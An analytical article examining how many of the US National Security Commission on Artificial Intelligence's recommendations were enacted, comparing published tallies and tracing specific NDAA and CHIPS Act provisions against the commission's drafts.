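# The claim that most recommendations of the US AI commission became law

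## The commission, its recommendations and how they reached Congress

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body that Congress created in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop and use AI for security and defense. Its leaders, and the private nonprofit its chair later founded, have said that Congress wrote much of the commission's advice into law, mainly through the annual defense policy acts and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Published figures for how much became law range from about a fifth of the commission's recommendations to two-thirds of the legislation it drafted.

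Congress set up the commission in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, a defense policy act that it passes every year. According to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress and the executive branch nominated the commission's 15 members and gave them the task of advising both the president and Congress. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Several members came from large technology companies: Safra Catz from Oracle, Andrew Jassy from Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz from Microsoft and Andrew Moore from Google. Most of the others were research directors, technology investors or former officials. None was a sitting member of Congress, so none could vote there on the commission's recommendations. The commission began work in the spring of 2019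 and closed on October 1, 2021.

### Counting the recommendations

The commissioners decided early to give their advice in stages. After a short initial report in July 2019, they issued five main documents.

| Document | Recommendations | Calling on Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, November 2019 | None (27 "preliminary judgments") | – |
| First-quarter memo, March 2020 | 36, or 45 with sub-items, plus a classified annex | 35 of the 45 |
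| Second-quarter memo, July 2020 | 34 | At least 6 |
| Second interim report and third-quarter memo, October 2020 | 66 | At least 20 |
| Final report, March 2021 | 16 chapters; no total in the preface | Depends on the level counted |

The count of recommendations starts in March 2020, because the judgments of November 2019 only framed the research that followed. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) has six public sections, or "tabs", with 36 recommendations in total. The tab on computer chips and 5G networks splits three broad recommendations into twelve actions, and counting those actions instead brings the total to 45. A seventh tab, on foreign threats, went to Congress and the executive branch as a classified annex, so outsiders cannot count all the recommendations.

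The commission addressed 35 of the 45 items to Congress, seeking legislation or money, and nine only to the executive branch. The remaining item, a list of six research priorities, has no clear addressee. But not all of the 35 depend on Congress, and 18 of them also include a separate action for the executive branch. For example, the commission recommended a steering committee on emerging technology with three joint chairs: the principal deputy director of national intelligence and, from the Pentagon, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It acknowledged that the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence could create the committee themselves, but asked Congress to write it into the NDAA so that it would outlast changes of leadership. If the two had created it by directive, the government would have followed the recommendation without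 any law, and it would count as adopted but not enacted.

For the July 2020 memo the figure in general circulation is 35. The contents list of NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* has 33 numbered recommendations and one without a number, which makes 34. Most of them concern the internal business of the Defense, State and Commerce departments. Only four come with draft legislative text:

- wider use of laboratory funds at the Defense Department
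- a National Reserve Digital Corps of part-time technologists
- a United States Digital Service Academy
- a power for the Treasury to demand filings on certain foreign investments in AI

Two more recommendations, both about the State Department, explicitly mention Congress. One is that Congress hold hearings, a recommendation that no statute could fulfil.

In October 2020 the co-chairs gave a total of 66 recommendations, which matches the count of numbered items in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020). Of these, 28 concern talent and education. The summary names Congress or its committees in 20 of the 66, but more than 20 depend on Congress because some of the others would also need money from it, such as a dedicated fund for moving AI prototypes out of the laboratory.

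The final report's recommendations are the hardest to count because they appear at several levels of detail. Its 16 chapters carry the broad recommendations, "Blueprints for Action" break these into steps for particular departments, and the commission also supplied draft statutes and executive orders. The part on government talent is an example. In *Joint Written Testimony* to two House subcommittees, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) gave the broad recommendation as scaling up digital talent in government, and listed three new institutions under it: the academy, the civilian reserve corps and a Digital Corps for technologists already in government, modeled on the Army Medical Corps. The commission had already published draft law for the first two in July 2020, with about ten pages of its memo's appendix on the academy and about four on the reserve corps. The same proposal can therefore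 be counted correctly as one recommendation, as three, or as at least two draft provisions.

The academy and the reserve corps also show why the recommendations in each document cannot simply be added together. The three memos of 2020 contain 145 items at the finer level of counting, but many of these recur. The commission proposed a White House technology council in both October 2020 and March 2021, along with a second National Defense Education Act to pay for science and engineering students. All three memos of 2020 proposed scholarships in exchange for government service, each in a somewhat different form. Other proposals grew over time. In March 2020 the commission wanted Congress to double non-defense spending on AI research to $2 billion for the coming fiscal year; a year later Schmidt and colleagues wanted it to double annually until it reached $32 billion in 2026. If Congress had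 met only the earlier target, it is not obvious whether that should count as adoption.

A total of everything the commission published counts its favorite ideas two or three times. Using only the final report would avoid this, and the commission had said all along that its final judgments would come in March 2021. But that total would probably leave out some of the commission's early successes, because Congress had already adopted some of the earlier recommendations in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, as NSCAI noted in the preface.

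Some of the commission's numbered recommendations endorse things that other people had already started. The March 2020 memo includes one supporting a Senate bill on 5G research and another asking Congress to keep funding a Defense Department chip program that it had fully funded for three years in a row. In October 2020, NSCAI backed the CHIPS for America Act, a bill to support semiconductor manufacturing, and a plan for a science and engineering corps. Such recommendations can be adopted without the commission having changed anyone's mind.

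### Writing for the defense act

Schmidt explained the commission's approach in June 2023, at an event held jointly by his nonprofit and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. In the transcript, FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, he recalled asking a friend with a doctorate on commissions how they go wrong. The friend told him that most fail because people write a nice report, everyone admires it "and then nothing happens". The commission therefore decided in advance to work through the NDAA and to write the legislation for Congress, an idea that Schmidt credited to its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. Schmidt called this "pretty arrogant", but reasoned that since Congress had asked the commission for help, it might as well hand over ready-to-use bills.

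Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, took a similar view at the same event. He had co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a parallel body on cybersecurity. Gallagher cited research by Kenneth Kitts and others that, by his summary, found that politicians mostly use commissions to look as if they have acted. He called the AI commission an exception and said his own had borrowed its method, because members of Congress welcome whatever makes their work easier. Four of his commission's members were sitting legislators, an advantage that Schmidt's commission lacked.

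Both men were praising commissions they had led, but the 2020 documents support their account of the method. NSCAI wrote in March 2020 that it was publishing early because Congress was then considering authorizations and appropriations for fiscal year 2021. It attached legislative language and, in 12 of the 45 items, named the NDAA as the vehicle. However, it drafted text for only four of the 34 recommendations of July 2020, so Congress could have taken up most of the draft provisions but few of the recommendations overall.

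Schmidt described a second channel of influence, which does not appear in any statute. Commission staff took jobs in government, where they served as the commission's "emissaries". He compared this to business, where a company is more likely to buy from you if one of your own people works there.

The NDAA suits a commission with ready-made text because it is almost certain to pass. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The armed services committees of the House and Senate each write a version, members add amendments, negotiators settle on a single text, and the president signs it. Few other bills are sure to pass, so members use this one for measures that might stall alone, including some only loosely connected to the military. By October 2020, for instance, supporters of the CHIPS for America Act had used amendments to get its provisions into both chambers' versions.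 The annual schedule also helps, because advice that reaches the committees in the spring can be law by the end of the year. Quarterly memos therefore made sense, since a single report in March 2021 would have missed a whole cycle.

The armed services committees routinely handle Pentagon hiring and reporting lines, but they have much less say over immigration or taxes. The commission wanted changes to both, including more visas and green cards for skilled workers and a 40 percent tax credit for chip factories and their equipment. In 2023 Schmidt still listed immigration reform as unfinished work.

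An NDAA can create an office, order a department to do something, or approve a level of spending, but it does not provide the money. That comes from appropriations acts, which other committees write and Congress passes separately. The commission often split its requests between the two kinds of committee. In March 2020, for example, NSCAI asked the armed services committees to require a short course on software and AI for the Defense Department's hiring staff, and asked appropriators to set aside $2.5 million for it. Congress could grant either request without the other, so a course required by law would count as enacted even if nobody had funded it.

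The gap matters more for the largest sums. The commission wanted about $1 billion more for non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2021, mostly for civilian agencies, including $450 million for the National Science Foundation. This meant raising those agencies' total budgets, which only appropriators could do. Most of its defense proposals were easier because they moved money within the existing defense total.

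Even a clear legal requirement may not be carried out. Speaking about his own commission, Gallagher said Congress had required a national cyber exercise and a plan for keeping the economy running after an attack, but that neither had happened "in a meaningful sense".

In March 2021 the commissioners promised to spend the commission's remaining time, about seven months, on getting their advice carried out. In October 2021, the month the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private nonprofit, to continue the work and widen it to other technologies. Bajraktari became its president and chief executive. SCSP has no mandate from Congress, but at the FDD event, nearly two years after the commission closed, Bajraktari said he was still handling many requests from Capitol Hill about draft legislation that had not passed.

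## What each published figure counted

The earliest claims about the commission's record with Congress included no figure. On December 8, 2020, during the House debate on the FY2021 NDAA, a member said the bill would implement "a number of the provisions" from a group under Schmidt and Work (Congressional Record, 2020). The member mistook the commission for a defense policy board. Congress enacted the bill on January 1, 2021, over a presidential veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*.

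In March 2021 NSCAI used almost the same words in the preface to its final report, writing that Congress had already adopted "a number of our recommendations" in that act and that the executive branch had taken up others. Schmidt and colleagues repeated the phrase to two House subcommittees on March 12. The commission did not give a total or name the recommendations in either place.

The act became law two months before the final report came out, so any recommendations Congress adopted in it came from the commission's earlier advice. In June 2021 an interviewer at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, asked Bajraktari which recommendations had become policy. He gave no number either, according to the think tank's *Transcript of the Background Discussion "Shaping the future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2021). He said that Congress was free to ignore the commission, so he had started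 with "low-hanging fruit" to build momentum, such as asking Congress to expand existing scholarship programs from 500 places to 1,000. The big proposals came in the final report, which he described as advice for people who want to "move mountains", so success with the early requests is a poor guide to how the later ones would fare.

### Nineteen recommendations and 190 laws

The commission gave its first count in late September 2021, just before it closed. It announced that the FY2021 NDAA contained "over 19" of its recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, which does not list them. The commission added that Congress was considering more of its recommendations for the FY2022 defense act and for science and technology bills outside defense.

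Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, gave the figure as 19, without qualification, to The Batch, an AI newsletter. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) describes some of what the 19 covered: testing military recruits for computational thinking, training human resources staff to develop AI talent, and funding AI research outside defense. The last two resemble requests in the March 2020 memo. Counting the research funding also suggests a loose definition of adoption, since an NDAA cannot provide the money.

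Rigler also told the newsletter that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. The department did this itself, so the bureau should not be among the 19. Government auditors later found that the bureau had not explained how it would avoid interfering with another agency with a similar mission.

The Batch, summarizing an article in Wired, reported a much larger number, saying that the commission's recommendations had gone into "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. That cannot be right. The Congress that passed the FY2021 NDAA enacted 344 public laws on all subjects in two years. The next Congress would have had to put the commission's advice into more than half that many laws in less than a year.

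The most likely explanation is that someone accidentally added a zero to the commission's figure, turning "over 19" into "over 190". The year also fits, because the act containing the 19 recommendations became law on January 1, 2021. Someone would also have had to describe the recommendations as laws. This is an inference from the wording, and the error could have happened at either publication.

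A published list would have made such a mistake easy to catch. The same defense act included recommendations from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and *NDAA Enacts 25 Recommendations from the Bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, from the Office of Senator Angus King, matches 25 of them to 27 provisions. For instance, Section 1705 carries out recommendation 1.4 by letting the federal cybersecurity agency hunt for threats on government networks without warning. The office separately counted another 50 cyber provisions that came from congressional committees, members and staff. According to FDD (2020), the commission had made 52 legislative recommendations, so Congress was about to adopt 48 percent of them. Anyone can check that figure against the act, but no comparable list for the AI commission's 19 has turned up.

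### Fifty-four pieces of legislation and two-thirds of the drafts

On June 12, 2022, Northrop (2022) wrote in *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt for the magazine The Wire China, that 54 "pieces of legislation written by the commission" had become law, nearly three times the previous figure. She gave no source and named none of the laws. The 54 were almost certainly provisions, not separate acts as the phrase suggests, because the commission wrote its text for insertion into larger bills.

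By that date, Congress had enacted the NDAAs for FY2021 and FY2022, so the 54 could include provisions of those laws but not of the FY2023 NDAA or the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. Northrop treated the China competition bill, from which the CHIPS and Science Act emerged, as a separate case of the commission's influence and noted that the House and Senate were still negotiating it. She also presented the 54 as an effect of the final report, which is partly wrong if the number includes provisions of the FY2021 NDAA, because that law was enacted before the report came out.

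If Northrop and the commission were counting the same kind of thing, Congress added 35 items to the original 19 in about a year and a half. Some probably came through the FY2022 defense act. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* reports that Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik secured "nearly a dozen" amendments based directly on the commission's recommendations in the House Armed Services Committee. Those amendments were in the committee's version of the bill, and negotiators could still have dropped them. Even if all survived, they would explain only about a third of the increase. The rest could have come from the Senate, other members or other bills.

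The two counts may also have used different units. A single recommendation can need several provisions, for example one to create an office and another to let it hire people, so 54 provisions could come from far fewer than 54 recommendations. The cyber commission had 27 provisions for 25 recommendations, so this splitting may not explain much of the gap, but the AI commission may have drafted differently.

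Schmidt gave his own figure a year later, at the FDD event in June 2023. He said that the commission had produced "some legislation candidates" and that "something like two-thirds of it" was now part of the NDAA. He was estimating aloud, and he didn't say how many drafts there were or which year's act he meant. He presumably meant the three NDAAs combined that had become law since the commission began sending Congress its drafts. He did not mention the CHIPS and Science Act in this answer.

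Schmidt measured the commission's success with its draft text. He did not claim that Congress had enacted two-thirds of the commission's recommendations, many of which had no draft text. If Congress had enacted all four drafts in the July 2020 memo, the commission could have reported complete success with them, even though only 12 percent of that memo's recommendations would have become law.

Northrop's and Schmidt's figures together give a rough total for the commission's drafts. If 54 provisions were two-thirds of them, the commission wrote about 81. "Something like two-thirds" might mean anything from 60 to 70 percent, which gives a range of about 77 to 90. This is only an inference from two separate statements, and neither speaker referred to the other's figure. It also assumes that the FY2023 NDAA added no provisions to the 54. If that act included another ten drafts, the same calculation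 would give 64 enacted out of about 96.

The commission's former leaders were vaguer in their later statements to the Senate. In late 2023, Bajraktari told a Senate forum on AI that Congress had "passed many of our legislative recommendations into law", but he named none of them (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). Schmidt's statement for a later session of the forum, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, cited the commission's advice but gave no count of what Congress had enacted. The October 2026 version of SCSP's home page also describes the commission's work without a count. We found no SCSP tally that names the FY2021 to FY2023 NDAAs together with the CHIPS and Science Act.

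Bajraktari was more specific about what was missing. He asked Congress to act on three of the commission's main proposals: appropriate $32 billion for non-defense AI research, create a technology council in the White House, and "establish and fund" a national research resource that would give researchers access to data and computing power. He had described the last one differently in June 2021, telling Stiftung Neue Verantwortung that a recommendation to create a national research cloud had been "adopted". Whether a tally should include it evidently depends on how much of it Congress has to enact for it to count.

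### The 20 percent figure

The lowest estimate has the weakest support. In an online encyclopedia's entry on the commission, volunteer editors put the share of recommendations implemented by December 2024 at "approximately 20%". They count action by Congress or the executive branch, so their figure does not measure how much became law. They do not give the total number of recommendations or say which ones they count as implemented.

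The editors cite two documents for the 20 percent figure. The first is a summary by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI of the AI provisions in the FY2022 NDAA. It covers only one act, so it cannot establish what share of all the commission's recommendations Congress and the executive branch had carried out by 2024. The second is a December 2024 report by a House task force on AI, which at least matches the date. The editors give no page number for it and do not indicate whether they took the percentage from the report or calculated it themselves. Until someone supplies the calculation, the 20 percent is best treated as an unsupported estimate.

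The 20 percent figure could still be correct. If each of Northrop's 54 provisions carried out a different recommendation, and no others were carried out, the total would have to be 270. Someone might reach that total by adding every step in the final report to the 145 items of 2020, but nothing shows that the editors did.

The table gives the terms of each figure. No itemized list is known for any of them.

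| Date | Given by | Figure | Thing counted | Total | Laws covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | NSCAI | "a number" | Recommendations | Not given | FY2021 NDAA |
| September 2021 | The commission, reported by ExecutiveGov | "over 19" | Recommendations | Not given | FY2021 NDAA |
| November 2021 | The Batch | "over 190" | Laws | Not given | Laws of 2021 |
| November 2021 | Rigler, in The Batch | 19 | Recommendations | Not given | FY2021 NDAA |
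| June 2022 | Northrop | 54 | "Pieces of legislation" | Not given | Not named |
| June 2023 | Schmidt, at the FDD event | "something like two-thirds" | Draft legislation | All drafts, number not given | "The NDAA", no year |
| December 2024 | Encyclopedia editors | "approximately 20%" | Recommendations | All recommendations, number not given | Any law or executive action |

### What to divide by

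The 19 is the easiest of these figures to turn into a share, because it refers to one act and the commission's earlier memos are public, but the result still depends heavily on which denominator is used.

| Denominator | Items | 19 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 memo, items addressed to Congress | 35 | 54% |
| March 2020 memo, recommendations | 36 | 53% |
| March 2020 memo, with sub-items | 45 | 42% |
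| March and July memos, items calling on Congress | At least 41 | At most 46% |
| All three 2020 memos, items calling on Congress | At least 61 | At most 31% |
| March and July memos, all items | 79 | 24% |
| All three 2020 memos, all items | 145 | 13% |

Only the March memo yields a majority, and only if at least 18 of the 19 came from it. The encyclopedia's editors do write that most of the March recommendations went into the FY2021 NDAA. Against the 36 recommendations, however, 19 is the smallest possible majority, so a single item from a later memo would bring the share down to half. (The commission's "over" leaves a little room.)

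A reader could also get a majority by mistakenly dividing 19 by the 35 recommendations in the July 2020 round, a total reported in Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. The result, 54 percent, is meaningless because the 19 did not all come from that round.

The items calling on Congress are the fairest denominator for judging whether Congress did most of what the commission asked of it. It is less clear whether to include the items from October 2020, because both chambers already had their own versions of the bill by then, which left little time to add anything new. The share that became law is at most 46 percent without the October items and at most 31 percent with them. Both figures are somewhat too low to the extent that the memos repeat requests, and both leave out the classified annex.

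This is a respectable result for such a commission. According to FDD, commissions that were not a response to a disaster have historically had about 31 percent of their recommendations adopted in full. The comparison is loose because the AI commission did not claim that Congress had adopted its 19 recommendations in full, and those 19 cover only one annual act.

The share of recommendations counted as adopted can rise considerably with time and a looser definition. *The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, an account by With Honor, an advocacy group that lobbied for both commissions' proposals, counts 116 recommendations from the cyber commission and its successor. The government had "implemented or nearly implemented" 78 of them, or 67 percent. That is well above the 48 percent for the FY2021 NDAA, but it includes executive action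 and unfinished work.

With Honor also counts 45 recommendations in the AI commission's final report, without explaining how it reached that total. It makes no sense to divide the 19 by those 45, which would give 42 percent, because the act came before the report. The most favorable calculation for the commission divides the 35 items that Congress apparently added between the FY2021 NDAA and June 2022 by the 45, which gives 78 percent. It requires all 35 to have come from the final report, though some could just as well be left over from 2020. It also divides legislative provisions by recommendations, so two or three provisions that carried out a single recommendation would count as two or three successes.

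## What counts as enacted: the defense acts

When the final report came out, Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) noted that the government had adopted some of the commission's earlier recommendations "either fully or partially". The published tallies do not separate full adoption from partial. Six grades cover most of what happened to the commission's advice:

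- adopted as asked: the statute requires substantially what the commission proposed
- adopted in weaker form: the statute keeps the idea but narrows it, makes it optional or gives it an end date
- turned into a study: the statute orders a report, plan or task force where the commission wanted action
- authorized without money: the statute permits a program that still needs an appropriation
- done by executive action: an official acted without needing a new law, so a successor can reverse it
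- not done

A recommendation should count as enacted "as asked" if the statute makes the same people do the same thing, even in different words. Requiring an exact match would be unfair, because NSCAI described its draft text of March 2020 as its staff's "best effort" and left the final drafting to Congress.

### Seven drafts and the FY2021 act

Much of the commission's advice entered the House bill in bundles. A list of amendments from the House Armed Services Committee (2020) includes one by Jim Langevin described only as "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA" and another by Elise Stefanik described as a package of the commission's recommendations. A separate amendment by Jackie Speier, on measuring programming skill, has almost the same title as one of the commission's drafts but doesn't mention the commission. Counting only the labeled amendments could therefore miss some of the commission's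 influence.

Seven of the March 2020 drafts have an obvious counterpart in the final act. This sample is not random, because it excludes by design the drafts that Congress ignored.

| What the commission drafted | Section of the FY2021 NDAA | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on direct hiring of AI staff | 1751 | As asked, or close to it |
| Defense microelectronics strategy | 276 | As asked, in part |
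| Direct reporting line for the Pentagon's AI director | 232 | Weaker |
| Steering committee on emerging technology | 236 | Weaker |
| Part-time research jobs for professors | 249 | Weaker |
| Exchange of AI staff with industry | 1102 | Weaker |
| Task force and pilot for a national AI research resource | 5106 | Study only |

A tally of provisions would score this as seven out of seven. A tally of recommendations adopted as asked would give two at most.

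The hiring guidance is the best match. The commission wanted the secretary of defense to tell the military departments to use faster hiring procedures for AI specialists and to let panels of experts, instead of personnel staff, judge applicants. Section 1751 has the same title as the commission's draft and the same requirement for a report to Congress within a year of the guidance, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XVII, Section 1751*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

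A law that requires only a study can sometimes fulfil a recommendation, as the microelectronics strategy shows. The commission had asked for a strategy that would consider a national laboratory for chip research. Thomas (2021) explains in *FY21 NDAA Enacted*, a summary for the American Institute of Physics, that Section 276 requires the Pentagon to assess that idea.

The director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office that the Pentagon set up in 2018 to put AI into military use, reported to the department's chief information officer. The commission wanted the director to report to the secretary of defense, or to the deputy secretary if the secretary delegated the job, and its draft set no end date. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), Section 232 made the director report to the deputy secretary "without intervening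 authority", but only for two years. The requirement would continue after January 1, 2023 only if the deputy secretary decided that it should and notified Congress at least 30 days before the two years ran out.

The direct reporting line lasted longer than the two years, but it has since ended. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a new office to succeed the JAIC, led by a Chief Digital and AI Officer who reported directly to her. On August 14, 2025 a later deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, issued a memo moving the office under the under secretary for research and engineering, without Congress repealing any law. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion", though supporters of the move argued that it would bring research and deployment closer together.

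Congress could have given the office firmer protection. In the FY2024 NDAA, it required the head of another Pentagon technology office, the Defense Innovation Unit, to report directly to the secretary. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Harrigan filed in the House in 2026, would rewrite the section of law that had contained the JAIC's reporting line, but filing an amendment does not make it law.

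Congress weakened the steering committee proposal more. The commission's draft itself created the committee, with one chair from the intelligence community and two from the Pentagon. Under section 236, the secretary of defense "may" create it, all the named members are Pentagon officials, and the section expired on October 1, 2024. The commission had wanted the permanence of a statute, which an optional committee with an end date lacks. The difference between requiring and allowing the committee is easy to miss. Even Thomas, whose summary is careful, writes that the act directs the department to establish it.

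Congress later returned to the idea in Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, which requires an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Its job, preparing the Pentagon for advanced AI, is narrower than what the commission proposed in 2020, and it must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. It seems to derive from that proposal, but the resemblance does not prove that the commission inspired it.

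The commission wanted at least ten part-time or fixed-term research posts for professors, five of them for AI, in each of five places: the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 249* sets the same numbers, but only for the Defense Department. Congress therefore required at least 10 posts instead of at least 50.

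With the industry exchange, Congress did the reverse, keeping most of the offices and dropping the numbers. This existing program lets Pentagon employees work temporarily at a company, and company employees at the Pentagon. The commission wanted to use it to bring in AI expertise. Its draft set targets, including five new exchange programs with 20 participants each, all focused on companies working on AI. Section 1102, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XI, Section 1102*, has no targets. It requires exchanges with companies working on the Pentagon's "modernization priorities" and mentions AI only in a clause about briefings to Congress.

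AI was one of 11 modernization priorities in 2020, so the Pentagon could comply without exchanging any AI specialists. Guidance from the Department of Defense (2022) likewise describes section 1102 as a requirement to work on modernization priorities and to limit conflicts of interest. The commission had also wanted promotion boards to treat an exchange as equal to full-time study at a military college, but Congress required only that the services consider it in later assignments. The annual briefings were to run for five years after the first, so the last was due in mid-2026.

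The commission's draft for the national research resource set up a task force to design it and then a five-year pilot to build it. Congress included the task force in the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, which passed as part of the defense act, but left out the pilot. That is how Bajraktari could count the resource as adopted in 2021 and still ask for it in 2023. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order.

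One provision of the same act authorized spending without providing the money. The commission wanted the government to support open 5G networks as an alternative to Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Section 9202 created a fund for 5G technology, but Thomas noted in March 2021 that it still needed a separate appropriation. Congress provided one in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Tallies from 2021 and 2023 could therefore grade the provision differently and both be correct.

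### Section 247 and the later acts

President Biden signed the FY2022 NDAA on December 27, 2021. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) describes several provisions that resemble the commission's advice. In October 2020, NSCAI had asked Congress to keep supporting the Naval Community College, an online school for sailors and marines, and section 557 formally established it. The commission had also called for shared data, software tools and computing for defense researchers. Section 1531 required a plan for such infrastructure within 180 days but did not create the infrastructure itself.

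Section 247 is the only provision in Stanford HAI's summary with the commission's name in its title. It required the secretary of defense to report to the congressional defense committees every year for two years on each recommendation that concerned the department. The secretary had to state whether the department intended to carry out each one and, if so, include a timeline, a plan and any extra money or legal powers needed. The secretary also had to justify any judgment that a recommendation was unwise or unworkable, or that the department was already carrying it out under another program. The full text is in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*.

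The last of these answers would have been the most useful for judging the commission's influence, because it would have shown which advice the Pentagon was following anyway.

Congress weakened this provision too. The version filed with the House Rules Committee in September 2021 required two briefings to Congress a year, and a list in the president's budget of the defense programs and funding that advanced the commission's recommendations. The final text requires one briefing a year, which must cover funding, and omits the budget list, so the funding information would not necessarily be public.

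The reporting requirement ran out in December 2023. The law did not require the Pentagon to publish its answers, and no public copy has turned up, although one may exist. So it remains unknown how many recommendations the Pentagon accepted, rejected or was already carrying out. Counting Section 247 as an enacted recommendation would also inflate the tally, because the section concerns the commission's recommendations but did not require the Pentagon to carry out any of them.

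At least two provisions of the FY2023 act have a visible link to the commission's work. Section 7224 cites the commission's recommended practices for responsible AI and requires the White House budget office to consider them, though not to adopt them, when it writes guidance for federal agencies. The other provision created a Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy, which sounds like one of the commission's best-known proposals but is much smaller.

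### The largest proposals

The commission had proposed a United States Digital Service Academy, a new university that would train civilian technologists for government as West Point trains army officers. The academy in the FY2023 act is a scholarship program for students at existing universities, who then owe the Defense Department a period of work. This is at best a weaker form of the proposal, and it may draw as much on older cybersecurity scholarships as on the commission's work. NSCAI (2020) had warned, in the memo that proposed the university, that many of its ideas would take "consensus building and hard policy engineering".

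The proposal to give green cards to people who earn doctorates in AI and related fields came closer to passing. In February 2022 the House approved an exemption from the annual green-card limits for people with science and engineering doctorates, as part of its China competition bill. Negotiators left it out of the final CHIPS and Science Act. The FY2021 NDAA had only ordered studies on the subject, such as Section 283's comparison of how the United States and China recruit researchers.

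The commission also wanted a technology council in the White House, to put AI and related technologies at the center of national decisions, and a presidential technology adviser to lead a national strategy. Section 9412 of the FY2021 act directed the president to set up a similar-sounding body, the Industries of the Future Coordination Council, to coordinate work across agencies. That council evidently did not satisfy Bajraktari, who was still asking for the commission's version in late 2023.

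The spending target was the most ambitious of the four. The commission called for $32 billion for non-defense AI research in 2026, about 33 times the $973 million that federal agencies had requested for fiscal year 2020. Here too, Congress responded by asking for a plan. Section 9412 of the FY2021 act told the White House science office to propose a way to raise research spending to $10 billion a year by 2025 for "industries of the future," a term the Trump administration had used for five fields, including AI. Even if Congress had fully funded that plan, AI would have received less than a third of the commission's figure.

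In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group on AI still described the $32 billion as a goal. Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, 2026, and there is no sign of an appropriation on that scale. There is also no sign of a statute that creates the university, the green-card exemption or the council as the commission proposed them. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thin, so a small provision in a large bill could have been missed, though an annual appropriation of $32 billion is unlikely to have been.

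### The cyber commission's scorecard

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's successor project grades every one of that commission's recommendations each year. Nobody has publicly done this for the AI commission. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) uses five grades. "Implemented" means that Congress passed a law, the president issued an order or someone took "other definitive action". "Nearing implementation" covers partial adoption and measures with a clear path to approval. "On track" can mean merely that Congress is considering a bill. The two lowest grades are for recommendations with limited progress or serious obstacles.

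The headline share depends on how many of these grades count as success. The table applies three definitions to the 82 recommendations in the cyber commission's original report.

| Year | Implemented | Plus nearing implementation | Plus on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 35% | 79% |
| 2022 | 30% | 59% | 85% |
| 2023 | 40% | 68% | 90% |
| 2024 | 48% | 79% | 91% |
| 2025 | 35% | 70% | 87% |

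In 2025, the same record supports a figure of about a third, more than two-thirds or nearly nine-tenths, depending on the definition. "Most" is false on the strictest definition and true on the other two. The project has tended to lead with a generous figure. *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) opened with "about 80 percent", which matches the top two grades combined. None of these figures is the share enacted by Congress, because even the top grade includes executive action.

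Totals of the grades can also be wrong. Ma writes that "more than three-quarters" of a larger set of 116 recommendations are implemented or nearing implementation, but the accompanying chart shows 42 in the top grade and 37 in the next, a total of 79, or 68 percent.

The scorecard's count of fully implemented recommendations fell from 39 in 2024 to 29 in 2025, which Ma attributes to budget and staff cuts, vacant leadership posts and closures. In August 2025, for example, the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a cyber threat intelligence center that the commission had wanted to strengthen. The AI commission's figures from 2021 and 2022 have not been revised in this way. Its "over 19" probably included the steering committee and the JAIC reporting line. If so, at least one of the 19 has expired and the Pentagon has reversed another.

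## Who gets the credit: the CHIPS and Science Act

Comparing the commission's advice with the statutes shows how closely Congress followed it, but not whether Congress acted because of it. A recommendation and a law can be related in three ways:

- content: the law does what the commission recommended
- wording: the law uses text that the commission wrote
- cause: the law would not have passed in that form without the commission

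A law can match a recommendation because Congress and the commission both took the idea from someone else. Even if a law contains the commission's sentences, Congress might have passed it anyway in slightly different words.

A tally can show that laws match the commission's recommendations in content if the tally's author publishes the list behind it, and in wording if someone also compares the texts. It cannot show whether the commission caused the match, because that depends on what Congress would have done without the commission. The evidence on that question is indirect: who proposed what first, and what lawmakers said about their reasons.

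The commission sometimes claimed credit for legislation. In September 2021 it wrote on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law, but it did not name any of them in the post. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reproduces the post.

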